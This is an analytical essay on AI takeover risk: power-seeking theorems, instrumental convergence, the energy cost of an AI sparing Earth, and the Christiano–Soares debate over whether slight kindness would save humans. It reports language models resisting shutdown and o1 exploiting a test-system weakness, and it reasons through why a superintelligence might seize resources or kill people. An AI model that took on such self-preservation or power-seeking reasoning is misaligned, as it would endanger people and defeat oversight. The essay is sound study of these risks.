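The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the general case in two 2008 papers. As Bostrom summarises them, all advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", which Omohundro defines as tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. He and Bostrom did the most to establish the idea that an agent would seek to survive, keep its goals, and gain resources and intelligence.

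Bostrom prefers to speak of instrumental goals, because "drive" suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist. Most people have no drive to fill in a tax return. They do it because failing to would cause trouble for nearly everything else they want. He lists five instrumental goals that he expects very different agents to share:

1. Survival. If a goal reaches into the future, an agent that still exists then can do more to achieve it.
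2. Keeping the same final goal. An agent that stops wanting paperclips will probably make fewer of them, which is bad by the standard it has now.
3. Better thinking. A more intelligent and better informed agent makes better decisions, whatever it is deciding about.
4. Better technology. An agent that builds anything gains from building it faster, more reliably, and with less material and energy.
5. More resources. Matter and energy are what an agent builds with, and advanced technology could turn them into almost anything.

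The fifth, resource acquisition, matters most here. With more resources, a superintelligence could think faster and for longer, keep backup copies, strengthen its defences or create whole simulated civilisations. Any of these could use up more than a planet. People often gather wealth for status, but Bostrom calls it entirely unwarranted to conclude that a superintelligence with no neighbours to impress would want only enough hardware to run its own mind.

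All five items on Bostrom's list have exceptions. Software that can copy itself may not mind losing one copy if another keeps pursuing the same goal. An agent that can get reliable advice may not need much intelligence of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. Even a singleton might refuse to develop a useful weapon if it feared that its own government could break up. The list describes what agents have reason to do when nothing else outweighs it, and Bostrom warns that it doesn't make their specific actions easy to predict.

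An agent might also have good reasons to change its final goal. For example, others may refuse to make deals with an agent they don't trust. If they can inspect its goals, it could win their trust by coming to value keeping its promises for its own sake. Such a deal could protect humans, but only if they could inspect the AI's goals and had something it wanted.

A further-reaching objection, called the timing problem, is that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals at all. An agent reasons badly about means when it has a goal and fails to take the steps the goal requires. Suppose an AI pursues paperclips as well as it can until noon, then drops the goal. After noon it can't be failing to pursue a goal it no longer has, so it never reasons badly about means.

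The best reply to the objection that an AI might abandon its goal is Häggström's, which Bostrom had already made in 2003. A paperclip maximiser still wants paperclips when it decides whether to drop that goal, so choosing a future with fewer of them would be a mistake by its own standard. The objection is stronger when goals change without any decision, as people's often do. Bostrom concedes that his argument need not apply to people, because they often have no clearly identifiable top goal. It may not apply to a trained AI with many competing motives either. But an AI that might want something else next year would still demand resources, because it has a use for matter and energy today and its next goal would probably give it a use for them too.

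### A theorem about keeping options open

So far the argument rests on examples. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) sets out to prove a version of it. The paper mentions another example, from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined an AI that turns the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Critics had dismissed such stories as attributing human urges to machines. The theorem is meant to show that a tendency to seek power can come from the structure of the agent's situation, without such urges.

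Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a fixed number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy specifies an action for each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. They keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask how often a particular action is optimal.

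Suppose an AI can either shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. Each outcome lasts forever, and the AI cares only about its average reward in the long run, so nothing that happens on the way matters. If we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome has a one in four chance of getting the highest reward. Staying on is therefore the best choice three times in four. If it led to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be the best choice 99 times in 100. Even an AI with no instinct to survive would usually stay on, because it usually has to do so to reach the outcome it wants most.

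The theorem doesn't require random draws. Four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these give the highest reward to shutting down, and the other 18 give it to an outcome that requires staying on. The same is true of any four different numbers, including carefully chosen ones.

Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping some states for others would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. Suppose also that neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Being caught leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities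 open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

They also define an agent's power in a state, roughly as how well it could do from there on average across many goals. If each reward in the small case is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutting down has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, while staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

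However, gaining more power is not always the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action leads to a state that is better on average across goals, but it is optimal for only one goal in three because it is a detour for the rest.

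### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows which state it is in. The result about avoiding shutdown also assumes that only the agent's long-run average reward matters. Real environments are messier, but Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold there too.

A more serious limit is that the theorem is about optimal policies. The paper acknowledges that even superhuman systems rarely learn the optimal policy in a complicated environment. A trained system might miss the advantages of staying on, or have habits that lead it to accept being switched off. The theorem shows which behaviour a reward function would favour in a perfect agent, but not what training on that function would produce.

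"Most" again refers to a count. The theorem counts each rearrangement of the rewards once, but designers don't pick rearrangements at random. Turner and colleagues point this out and add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They worry that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage the wrong kind of power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't prove this claim about engineering.

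The theorem also supports few conclusions about matter and energy. It shows that a perfect agent would tend to keep its options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such an agent would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

One example in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" points towards preservation. The paper's results suggest that a robot crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. Humanity and the living Earth are much harder to replace than a vase, so an AI that wasn't sure what it would want later might have a reason not to destroy them yet. The reason is weak, because taking the Earth apart would also give the AI options, such as everything it could build from the material.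 A paperclip maximiser already knows what it wants, and it would give up the option of having a biosphere if that meant more paperclips.

### What counts as more power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a result that assumes less about the world than earlier theorems, which rely on quite specific models. One by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, for instance, divides the world into regions and sets rules for how the resources in each grow. Tarsney assumes only that the agent maximises expected utility, makes a finite series of choices, and ends up with one of a finite number of outcomes. Its goal comes from a random draw that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no goal in advance, and has no chance of producing an agent indifferent to everything.

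He measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it than not, because some agents will want one of the extra lotteries and the rest lose nothing by having them. If the position widens the range in every direction, so that the agent can do better whatever it wants, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

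Survival fits this pattern because a dead agent has only one lottery, whatever happens without it, and a living agent can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power nearly fit, since they help with so many things, but Tarsney warns that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to say that they help with every goal.

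The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow agrees that most agents share some instrumental goals, but he doesn't think power is one of them. In a passage Tarsney quotes, he complains that certain definitions of power make it true but uninteresting that agents have a reason to want it. If power means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, then of course everyone has a reason to want it. Tarsney answers that his results do more than restate a definition, because they also imply that an agent will accept some sacrifice or risk to reach a position that widens its options in every direction, as long as the risk is small enough. He concedes that such positions are rare, because nearly every real choice opens some possibilities and closes others.

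Tarsney tries to address this by allowing outcomes to trade places, so that an agent can compare positions that lead to different outcomes. The results become weaker, and he proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses an example with four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In a second position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the other three with a sixth each.

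An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other three equally should take the first position, where it can avoid the bad outcome completely, because the second leaves a one-in-six chance of that outcome. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent to the others should take the second, where its chance of success is one half instead of one third. Neither position simply gives an agent more power, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goal.

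Tarsney distinguishes between agents that are easy to please and agents that are hard to please. A paperclip maximiser is very hard to please, since nearly every possible future contains far fewer paperclips than the best one. An easy-to-please AI is satisfied with most futures and mainly wants to guard against the few it dislikes. It might take control of weapons, or of any laboratory that could build a rival AI, and have little to gain from taking farmland. That could be grim for human freedom and still leave billions of people alive.

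Gallow's and Tarsney's doubts carry less weight if an AI could become all-powerful. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better than having absolute power, however easily its goals are satisfied, and coming very close to it is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power than of one with many rivals of similar strength. For an AI with such rivals, seeking power is risky and may mean giving up other things it values. The orthodox argument is therefore strongest when the AI is a singleton, since a singleton is much closer to the first case.

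Even absolute power need not harm anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza, and none has lost anything. People compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Humans want to go on living and eating, so if an AI needs the same land and sunlight for something else, either the humans or the AI must do without.

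### From having a reason to acting on it

An agent can have a reason to do something and not do it. A person could usually earn more money by neglecting her friends, and money would help with most of her goals, but she also cares about her friends. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* mainly objects that an AI would not necessarily seek power just because power would help it achieve a goal. Agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the rest for one. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that the AI cares so little about the consequences that it would be willing to disempower all of humanity.

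The objection doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser, which has only one goal and so has no others to sacrifice. It is much stronger against the AI that training seems more likely to produce, with a mixture of motives taken partly from human writing. But having many goals doesn't help humans by itself, because an AI with ten goals that don't concern humans has ten uses for the Earth's material. A goal that the loss of humans would set back, or a dislike of seizing power, would restrain it. Tarsney allows for such a dislike, but observes that someone who knows nothing about an AI's motives has no more reason to expect it than a love of power.

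Existing language models give some evidence of instrumental reasoning. A model that resists shutdown so that it can finish a task, as in the tests Carlsmith discusses, is showing self-preservation, the first item on Bostrom's list, and it need not fear death to do so. The goal-directedness study described earlier gives contrary evidence, and resisting shutdown to finish a task is very different from wanting a whole planet's resources. A model that stops when its task is done has a time-limited goal, so the argument for endless expansion applies to it only if it or a successor comes to want something that is never finished.

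## What it would cost to leave humans and Earth alone

An AI that leaves the Earth to humans gives up matter and sunlight it could have used. How much it gives up depends partly on what it spares, but more on how far it has already spread when it decides. Simple arithmetic with well-known physical quantities is mostly enough to estimate the amount.

### Sunlight, energy and matter

Sandberg's *Dyson Sphere FAQ* considers a sphere around the Sun with the same radius as the Earth's orbit and a surface about 600 million times as large as the Earth's. The Earth intercepts light only across its disc, which has a quarter of its surface area, so it should receive about one part in 2.4 billion of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion with less rounding.

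A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts. The Sun puts out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so they need about 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of its output. This covers only the energy people get from food. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) cites a figure of 180,000 terawatt-hours for the world's energy use in 2022, an average of about 20 trillion watts. That is about 25 times what the bodies need, but still only 5 parts in 10¹⁴ of the Sun's output.

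The Earth would supply more material. Its mass is about 0.3 per cent of Jupiter's, but three or four per cent of the solid material that orbits the Sun. Lifting all of the Earth's matter out of its own gravity would take at least 2 × 10³² joules, about a week of the Sun's entire output. Asteroids have so little gravity that a builder would probably start with them.

An artificial habitat with 125 cubic metres of space for each of eight billion people would fill 1,000 cubic kilometres, about a billionth of the Earth's volume.

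### Waste heat

These shares are this small only if the AI can use everything else without harming the Earth. That is difficult because nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat.

Balbi and Lingam put this heat into a simple model of the climate, in which a planet warms until it radiates as much energy as it receives. Human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases people have released add 2.7. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight, so energy use would have to grow about 6,000-fold to add as much heat as sunlight does. In the model, that would make the surface about 55 degrees hotter. Growth of one per cent a year would take nearly 900 years to reach that level, which fits Balbi and Lingam's conclusion that such growth could make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable within about a thousand years. An AI whose industry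 doubled every year would reach it in less than thirteen years.

An AI could therefore kill everyone on the surface without wanting anything they owned. To avoid this, it would have to limit its industry on Earth or move most of it into space. It would have some reason to move anyway, since its own machines also need to stay cool.

*To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI might boil off the oceans to cool its computers. Evaporating them would absorb roughly 4 × 10²⁷ joules. Machines that used as much power as the Earth gets from the Sun would take about six hundred years to do it, or six years if they used a hundred times as much, and people would die long before the water ran out. The steam would release its heat again when it condensed, so unless the AI could get that heat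 off the planet, boiling the oceans would only postpone the overheating.

### A gap in the swarm

In space, an AI could surround the Sun with solar collectors. This is called a Dyson sphere, although most proposals involve a swarm of separate collectors in orbit. The swarm would also have to get rid of its heat. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) calculates that radiating the Sun's whole output at 255 kelvin takes as much surface area as a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit.

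A swarm of collectors inside the Earth's orbit would leave the Earth dark unless the swarm had a gap that followed the Earth. Such a gap would be hard to arrange because, as the page on the book's website points out, the collectors would orbit faster than the Earth. At half the Earth's distance from the Sun, each collector would overtake the Earth about every 200 days and would have to turn edge-on or move aside each time it passed between the Earth and the Sun.

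The gap would also have to be much larger than the Earth, because sunlight comes from the whole width of the Sun. If the collectors were at half the Earth's distance from the Sun, the gap would be about 700,000 kilometres across. That is one part in 180,000 of a complete sphere at that distance, or some 12,000 times the usual figure of one part in 2.2 billion. The AI could recover most of the difference by putting more collectors behind the gap to catch the light that would miss the Earth.

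Even with the gap, the Earth might overheat. It would get its normal sunlight, plus infrared radiation from the rest of the swarm. If the swarm radiated equally in every direction, the Earth would receive about twice as much energy as it does now. The AI would have to point its radiators away from the Earth, or cool the planet in some other way.

In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) finds that life on Earth could continue only if a sphere of solar cells around the Sun extended beyond the Earth's orbit, and even then the planet would need temperature control. His more modest design, a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, would generate electricity equal to 4 per cent of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than three degrees. If sparing the Earth meant stopping at 4 per cent, a superintelligence would give up an enormous amount of power. But the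 4 per cent seems to reflect how much silicon is available, and a superintelligence might not use silicon cells.

### How the price falls as an AI spreads

The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates how much power a civilisation could use if it controlled a planet, a star, a galaxy, or every galaxy it could ever affect. Dividing the Earth's sunlight and the 800 gigawatts by his figures gives the following shares:

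| What the AI controls | Power available | Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 800 gigawatts for human bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ watts | all of it | 4 parts in a million |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ watts | 1 part in 2.2 billion | 2 parts in 10¹⁵ |
| The galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ watts | 5 parts in 10²¹ | 2 parts in 10²⁶ |
| All galaxies within reach | 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts | 5 parts in 10³⁰ | 2 parts in 10³⁵ |

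Once an AI has a swarm around the Sun, sparing the Earth hardly slows it down. According to Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours*, launching spacecraft to every reachable galaxy would be a fairly simple task for a civilisation that could use a whole star. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) estimates that trillions of launches would use about 0.1 per cent of the Sun's output over a few thousand years. If the AI gave up one part in 2.2 billion of its power, a thousand-year launch programme would finish about 14 seconds late. A trillion probes of 50 tonnes each would together need less than a hundred-millionth of the Earth's mass.

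An AI still on Earth is in a different position because every mine, power station and factory it could use is on the same planet as eight billion people. Those people may also be dangerous to it. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Nate Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them might be easier than protecting everything against the next one. This risk is separate from any loss of sunlight. It might be small for an AI that already controlled the world's computer chips, but it could be decisive for one that had not yet gained control.

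### The price of waiting

An AI on Earth can still plan for when it controls a galaxy. If it cares about the distant future, it mainly loses time by sparing the Earth.

Delay reduces the number of galaxies that can be reached, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Galaxies beyond a certain distance are already out of reach, even for light sent today, and more pass that limit every year. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach and that about three are lost each year. The reachable volume shrinks by roughly one part in 5 billion a year. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, while a delay of a billion years would lose about 20 per cent. These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, which Ord warns is not settled science.

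They make it possible to check some widely discussed estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks preserving the Earth would probably cost less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping humans only as uploads might cost about a trillionth. (He still expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over.)

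At Ord's rate, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion and a year's delay loses one part in 5 billion. It would take a five-year delay to lose a billionth, so Greenblatt's estimate for the Earth is more than high enough if he is right about the delay. A delay of less than two days would lose a trillionth, so a figure that low is plausible only if the AI can scan people's brains while it expands.

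The length of the delay is the weakest part of the estimate, and Greenblatt gives no calculation for it. It depends largely on how fast the AI's industry grows. Suppose the AI moves into space when its industry is using one per cent of what the Earth could supply, instead of all of it. Its industry in space then starts a hundred times smaller and needs nearly seven doublings to catch up. That takes less than seven months if the industry doubles every month. If it doubles every year, the delay is almost seven years and the loss is slightly more than a billionth.

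The AI could lose more by delaying if there are other civilisations, because they might take galaxies that it would otherwise have reached first. If expanding civilisations typically start a billion light years apart, a year's delay would lose the AI about one part in 300 million of the galaxies it would otherwise have taken. A month's delay would lose it less than a billionth.

An AI might well spend a few years on better engines anyway before it launched anything. The volume a probe can reach grows with the cube of its speed, so *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* gives speed far more weight than an early start. Raising probe speed from 90 to 91 per cent of the speed of light would increase the reachable volume by more than 3 per cent, which would make up for a delay of over 150 million years.

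All this assumes a patient AI. At the five per cent yearly discount from the earlier example, an AI that delays by a month loses about 0.4 per cent of everything it hopes to gain, about four million times Greenblatt's billionth. He accepts impatience as an exception, but adds that an impatient AI would have less to gain from taking over and would be more willing to make a deal with humans. He also makes an exception for AIs in an industrial race that they cannot agree to slow down. Any one of them might lose a large part of its resources by keeping humans alive.

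### The argument that the Solar System is large

Some people think humans have nothing to fear from AIs because space is so large. The physicist Frank Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, sees no reason for humans and AIs to fight, since AIs can expand into the whole universe, and predicts that they "will leave the Earth, and never look back". In a talk reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber also expected AIs to realise that most resources are in space. Ugo Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, thinks humans and AIs will compete for land only for a while. He expects AIs to find better energy sources in space and perhaps leave most of the Earth to humans, with a boundary between them like the treeline between forest and grass.

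Most of the industry would probably go to space, which has more sunlight, more matter and more room for radiators. But an AI could do most of its work there and still have a use for the Earth. Tipler compares the AIs to the early humans who left the East African Rift Valley and asks whether anyone wants to go back, but millions of people live there today. He also expects everyone who wants to survive the death of the Sun to become an upload eventually, so his forecast offers little comfort to standard humans.

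In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't spare Earth just because doing so would use few of its resources. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French luxury-goods billionaire whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to about $77 of that fortune. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. The essay also rejects the idea that humans could keep their sunlight by trading for it.

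Readers objected that Arnault has given money to charity, around $100 million by one commenter's count. Another thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Yudkowsky had tried to preempt such replies by explaining that the comparison was narrow. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted one, but his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would. Someone else pointed out that humans would be only one of many causes a superintelligence could support, including all the earlier AIs that might want their own planet. One reader answered that humans already exist, so the AI cannot avoid choosing what happens to them.

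Yudkowsky is right to reject the argument that an AI would spare humans because doing so would take few of its resources. An AI with no reason to want humans alive would not use even a trillionth of its resources to keep them alive. He also notes that an AI that did care could keep everyone alive on a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth, even if the Solar System were much smaller.

The comparison with Arnault does not show that a superintelligence would lack such a motive. Yudkowsky has separate arguments for that, and the essay mostly takes it for granted. The comparison also does not show that an AI would want all the sunlight. To support that claim, Yudkowsky describes a security test of o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The program o1 had to break into had failed to start, so o1 used a weakness in the test system to start a new copy and make it output the answer. Yudkowsky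 expects companies to keep building AIs that do not give up, because those are the most profitable. If one escaped and ran quietly in the woods on a small solar panel, its makers would consider it a failure and build another. This is a good reason to expect persistent AIs, but not necessarily ones whose work is never finished.

The more resources an AI would lose by sparing humans, the stronger its motive to spare them must be. If sparing them delayed the AI by a month, it would lose one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe. That is a tiny fraction, but it amounts to a quarter of a galaxy, or more than ten billion stars. An AI whose utility is linear in resources would have to value keeping humans alive more than anything it could do with all those stars.

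## Whether slight concern for humans would be enough

The hard case is an AI that cares slightly about humans and far more about other things. Whether it would spare anyone depends on how much it cares about humans and in what way.

### Two ways to care slightly

Suppose an AI divides its resources between humans and paperclips and gives humans a weight of one millionth. Let *x* be the share it spends on humans and *y* the share it spends on paperclips, so that *x* + *y* = 1.

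If the AI has logarithmic utility, it maximises 0.000001 × ln *x* + 0.999999 × ln *y*, a form economists call Cobb-Douglas. With a logarithm, each doubling of the resources it devotes to something adds the same amount of utility, so the first small amounts it devotes to humans add a lot despite the tiny weight. Its utility is highest at *x* = 0.000001, where one more unit for humans would add as much as one more unit for paperclips. The AI therefore devotes a millionth of its resources to humans whether it owns a planet or a galaxy. If it owned all 20 billion galaxies in Ord's estimate, the humans' share would be 20,000 of them. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, so the humans' share would be more than a thousand times what is needed.

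If the AI has linear utility, it maximises 0.000001 × *x* + 0.999999 × *y*, where *x* is the amount of resources it spends on humans and *y* is the amount it spends on paperclips. A unit spent on paperclips always adds about a million times as much utility as a unit spent on humans, so the AI spends everything on paperclips. The weight on humans would have to exceed one half before they got anything.

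Logarithmic and linear utility are only two points on a scale. The table shows what the same weight of one millionth buys when the AI values both humans and paperclips in each of four ways:

| How the AI values resources | Share it spends on humans |
|---|---|
| Linear: twice as much counts twice as much | nothing |
| Square root: four times as much counts twice as much | one trillionth |
| Logarithm: each doubling adds the same amount | one millionth |
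| Reciprocal: each doubling halves the distance to a maximum | one thousandth |

If Greenblatt's cost estimates are right, the square-root AI could just about afford to keep humans as uploads, but not to keep the Earth.

The result doesn't depend on the logarithm making it infinitely bad to spend nothing on humans. Suppose instead that the AI gets a fixed bonus of a millionth of a point if humans survive, and values everything else logarithmically. If sparing humans takes a billionth of its resources, doing so lowers its score by about a billionth of a point, which is less than the bonus, so it spares them. The margin would be the same if the AI were a million times richer and gave up the same fraction.

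A linear AI could also have a fixed bonus for human survival, say one worth a thousand stars. A month's delay would lose it more than ten billion stars, so it wouldn't wait. If the reachable universe were ten billion times smaller, the same delay would lose it about one star, and humans would live. A larger reachable universe is therefore worse for humans if the AI is linear.

A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says Greenblatt confuses the two kinds of caring, valuing something slightly and giving it a small share of one's resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 spends her whole fruit budget on peaches, not one per cent of it on apples. The reader concludes that slight concern is useless by default and would matter only if the AI also had strongly diminishing returns or a taste for variety.

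Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources in an actual decision. He agrees that an AI might slightly prefer humans to survive and still take the extra galaxy, but he wouldn't call that enough caring. He also doesn't think his argument needs diminishing returns. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, because they care about what they do to those who already exist as well as about how matter ends up arranged. This answers the charge of confusion by defining slight caring as enough to affect the decision, but it leaves open how likely an AI is to care in that way.

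It seems that a superintelligence could understand scale without always wanting more of what it values, just as an engineer who knows exactly how much stronger a thicker beam is may still want only one bridge. Another reader disagrees, finding it absurd to expect a superintelligence to be as insensitive to scale as people are, since this would cripple its other abilities. A better reason to doubt that slight concern would be enough is that an AI could change as it thinks about its own goals. One commenter gives it a 50 per cent chance of ending up maximising its strongest motivation, because a mind with one dominant goal may be more stable than one that balances several.

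Current systems provide a little evidence. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose an investment portfolio. All twelve were averse to risk, to different degrees. In standard theory, a risk-averse agent has diminishing returns, like agent B in the opening example of this report. But the models' preferences shifted with the wording of the prompt, and adding an irrelevant option changed how they ranked the others, which violates a basic rule of consistent choice. Caution with a client's savings is weak evidence about what an AI would do with galaxies. Buchanan and Foster also found that a developer can train a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, so a company that wanted a less cautious AI could apparently make one.

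### Christiano's case for a little kindness

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made the best-known case that an AI might care about humans in the right way. He thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, but he objects to how confidently Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone would die.

Christiano defines kindness as caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist and trying to give them what they actually want. He measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend on this. People have some kindness, since they kill cows to get something they value but not for arbitrarily small reasons. He is confident that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on the preferences of weak agents. Anyone who is sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth must therefore be sure that it would be at least a million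 times less kind than humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed.

He also argues from the messiness of minds. If an AI has many varied motives, there are many chances for one of them to be kind. If it has a thousand independent motives, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is about 63 per cent, and a thousandth of its motivation is far more than humans need. This calculation depends on the motives being independent, as Christiano recognises. If they all grew out of the same training signal, they might all be kind or all be unkind.

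An obvious objection is that every species thinks its own quirks are universal. Expecting an AI to be kind because humans are would be as silly as expecting it to like ice cream because humans do. Christiano answers that the choice to ask about kindness didn't depend on humans having it, because any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether that AI would kill it. In that case, humans are a fair sample, though a sample of one.

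Yudkowsky argues, in Christiano's summary, that humans are a special case because they became kind through a series of accidents. They needed to trade favours but weren't intelligent enough to track kinship and debt exactly. They were usually allied with whoever lived nearby, and they understood others by imagining themselves in their place. Their religions also included the belief that morality was real. On this account, aliens have perhaps a 5 per cent chance of being kind, and AIs have almost none.

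Christiano thinks the list of causes of human kindness supports the opposite conclusion. If there are ten causes and each adds a little, other minds will probably have a different set of ten, and the totals should vary less than if there were only one cause, which humans might well have been lucky to have. An AI trained on human text has a similar list of causes. It learns to imitate people who are mostly kind, it does well in training when it is kind to its users, and everyone it deals with expects it to seem kind. These pressures look at least as strong as those that produced kindness in humans. None of them guarantees kindness, because an AI could learn to seem kind without being kind.

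Christiano finds one of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling. Evolution made people kind before they were very clever and had little time to correct this afterward, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness were a serious handicap in that training, Christiano expects that enough training would remove it. Whether competition after training would also remove it is a separate question.

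### Soares's reply

Soares concedes that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of weak agents, in precisely the right way, there is a decent chance that people alive today would have an enjoyable future. He doubts that the AI would do it in the right way. He prefers the word "pseudokindness" because "kindness" makes it sound as if everyone already knows what the AI would do.

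"Satisfying the preferences of weak agents" has many possible meanings. An AI might grant every wish people make, which perhaps only the most careful people would survive. It might instead act on what they say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want after long reflection. Nobody has said whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up. The AI could also care about other weak agents. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes observes that an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as humans would need many more resources to leave them all unharmed.

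Soares also denies that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if he could instead spend it on helping them become wiser creatures that understood friendship. Similarly, an AI could easily spare a tiny share of its resources for humans, but it may prefer to use that share for something else, even if the two options are very similar. An AI that likes human-like minds might prefer new ones, made to its own taste, to the eight billion humans who already exist. Another commenter compares this to a child whose wish for a pet is satisfied by a plush toy.

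Christiano replies that ordinary people don't help in this way. If they try to help some creatures and the creatures hate the proposed help, they try something else. They can notice that a person doesn't want to be murdered without a complete theory of what is good for her. He thinks it misleading to call this a narrow target.

Soares answers that he is less worried about help that people hate than about people agreeing to each small change and ending up as something they would have rejected at the start. He gives the example of teenagers, many of whom have foolish philosophies and might commit to them forever if they had the power.

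Christiano has the stronger argument on bare survival. The wish to stay alive is simple, nearly universal and easy to detect, so almost any reading of human preferences should include it. Soares came to think it somewhat more plausible that an AI with unplanned goals would keep existing humans and warp them to its liking, and he gave this a chance of at least one in a thousand. His objection remains strong against the hope that people would live as they choose.

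One commenter argues that an AI with a slight wish to help humans might upload them without asking, rather than keep them alive in biological form, because it predicted that they would be content with the result after thinking about it for a month. Greenblatt expects that an AI with any real concern would respect the wishes of people who consider uploading a form of death, because it would gain so little by overriding them. He thinks uploading people would delay the AI about as much as sheltering them, since either way it would have to find everyone and bring them to a scanner or a shelter.

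### Fragile value

The classic statement of Soares's worry about near misses is Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, which argues that human values have many parts and that losing even one could ruin the future. A mind with nearly every human value except boredom might find one excellent experience and repeat it until the end of time. A mind that lacked only a concern for conscious experience would make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky concludes that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it was shaped by values inherited in detail from human morals.

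The argument suggests that an AI with slight concern for humans could preserve them and still do something terrible to them. If it cared about human pleasure but not about variety, it might make everyone relive the same blissful minute forever, which would barely count as survival.

But most of the essay is about what happens to the universe as a whole, and humans need much less than a good universe to survive. In an essay on how people should treat agents with different values, Carlsmith separates two worries that writers on AI often merge. One is that AIs will kill everyone and take their property. The other is that AIs will gain control of the future and fill it with things humans consider worthless. To illustrate the difference, he imagines a group of people who love paperclips, obey the law, treat their neighbours well and fill their own garages with boxes of paperclips. Over time they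 become the richest and most powerful group by honest means, and most of the galaxies end up as paperclips. Carlsmith would regard this as a catastrophic waste, but nobody has been murdered and everyone else still has a large and secure place to live.

Even if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, people could still survive on a tiny protected part of an otherwise worthless universe. An AI would need only the part of human ethics that concerns leaving others alone.

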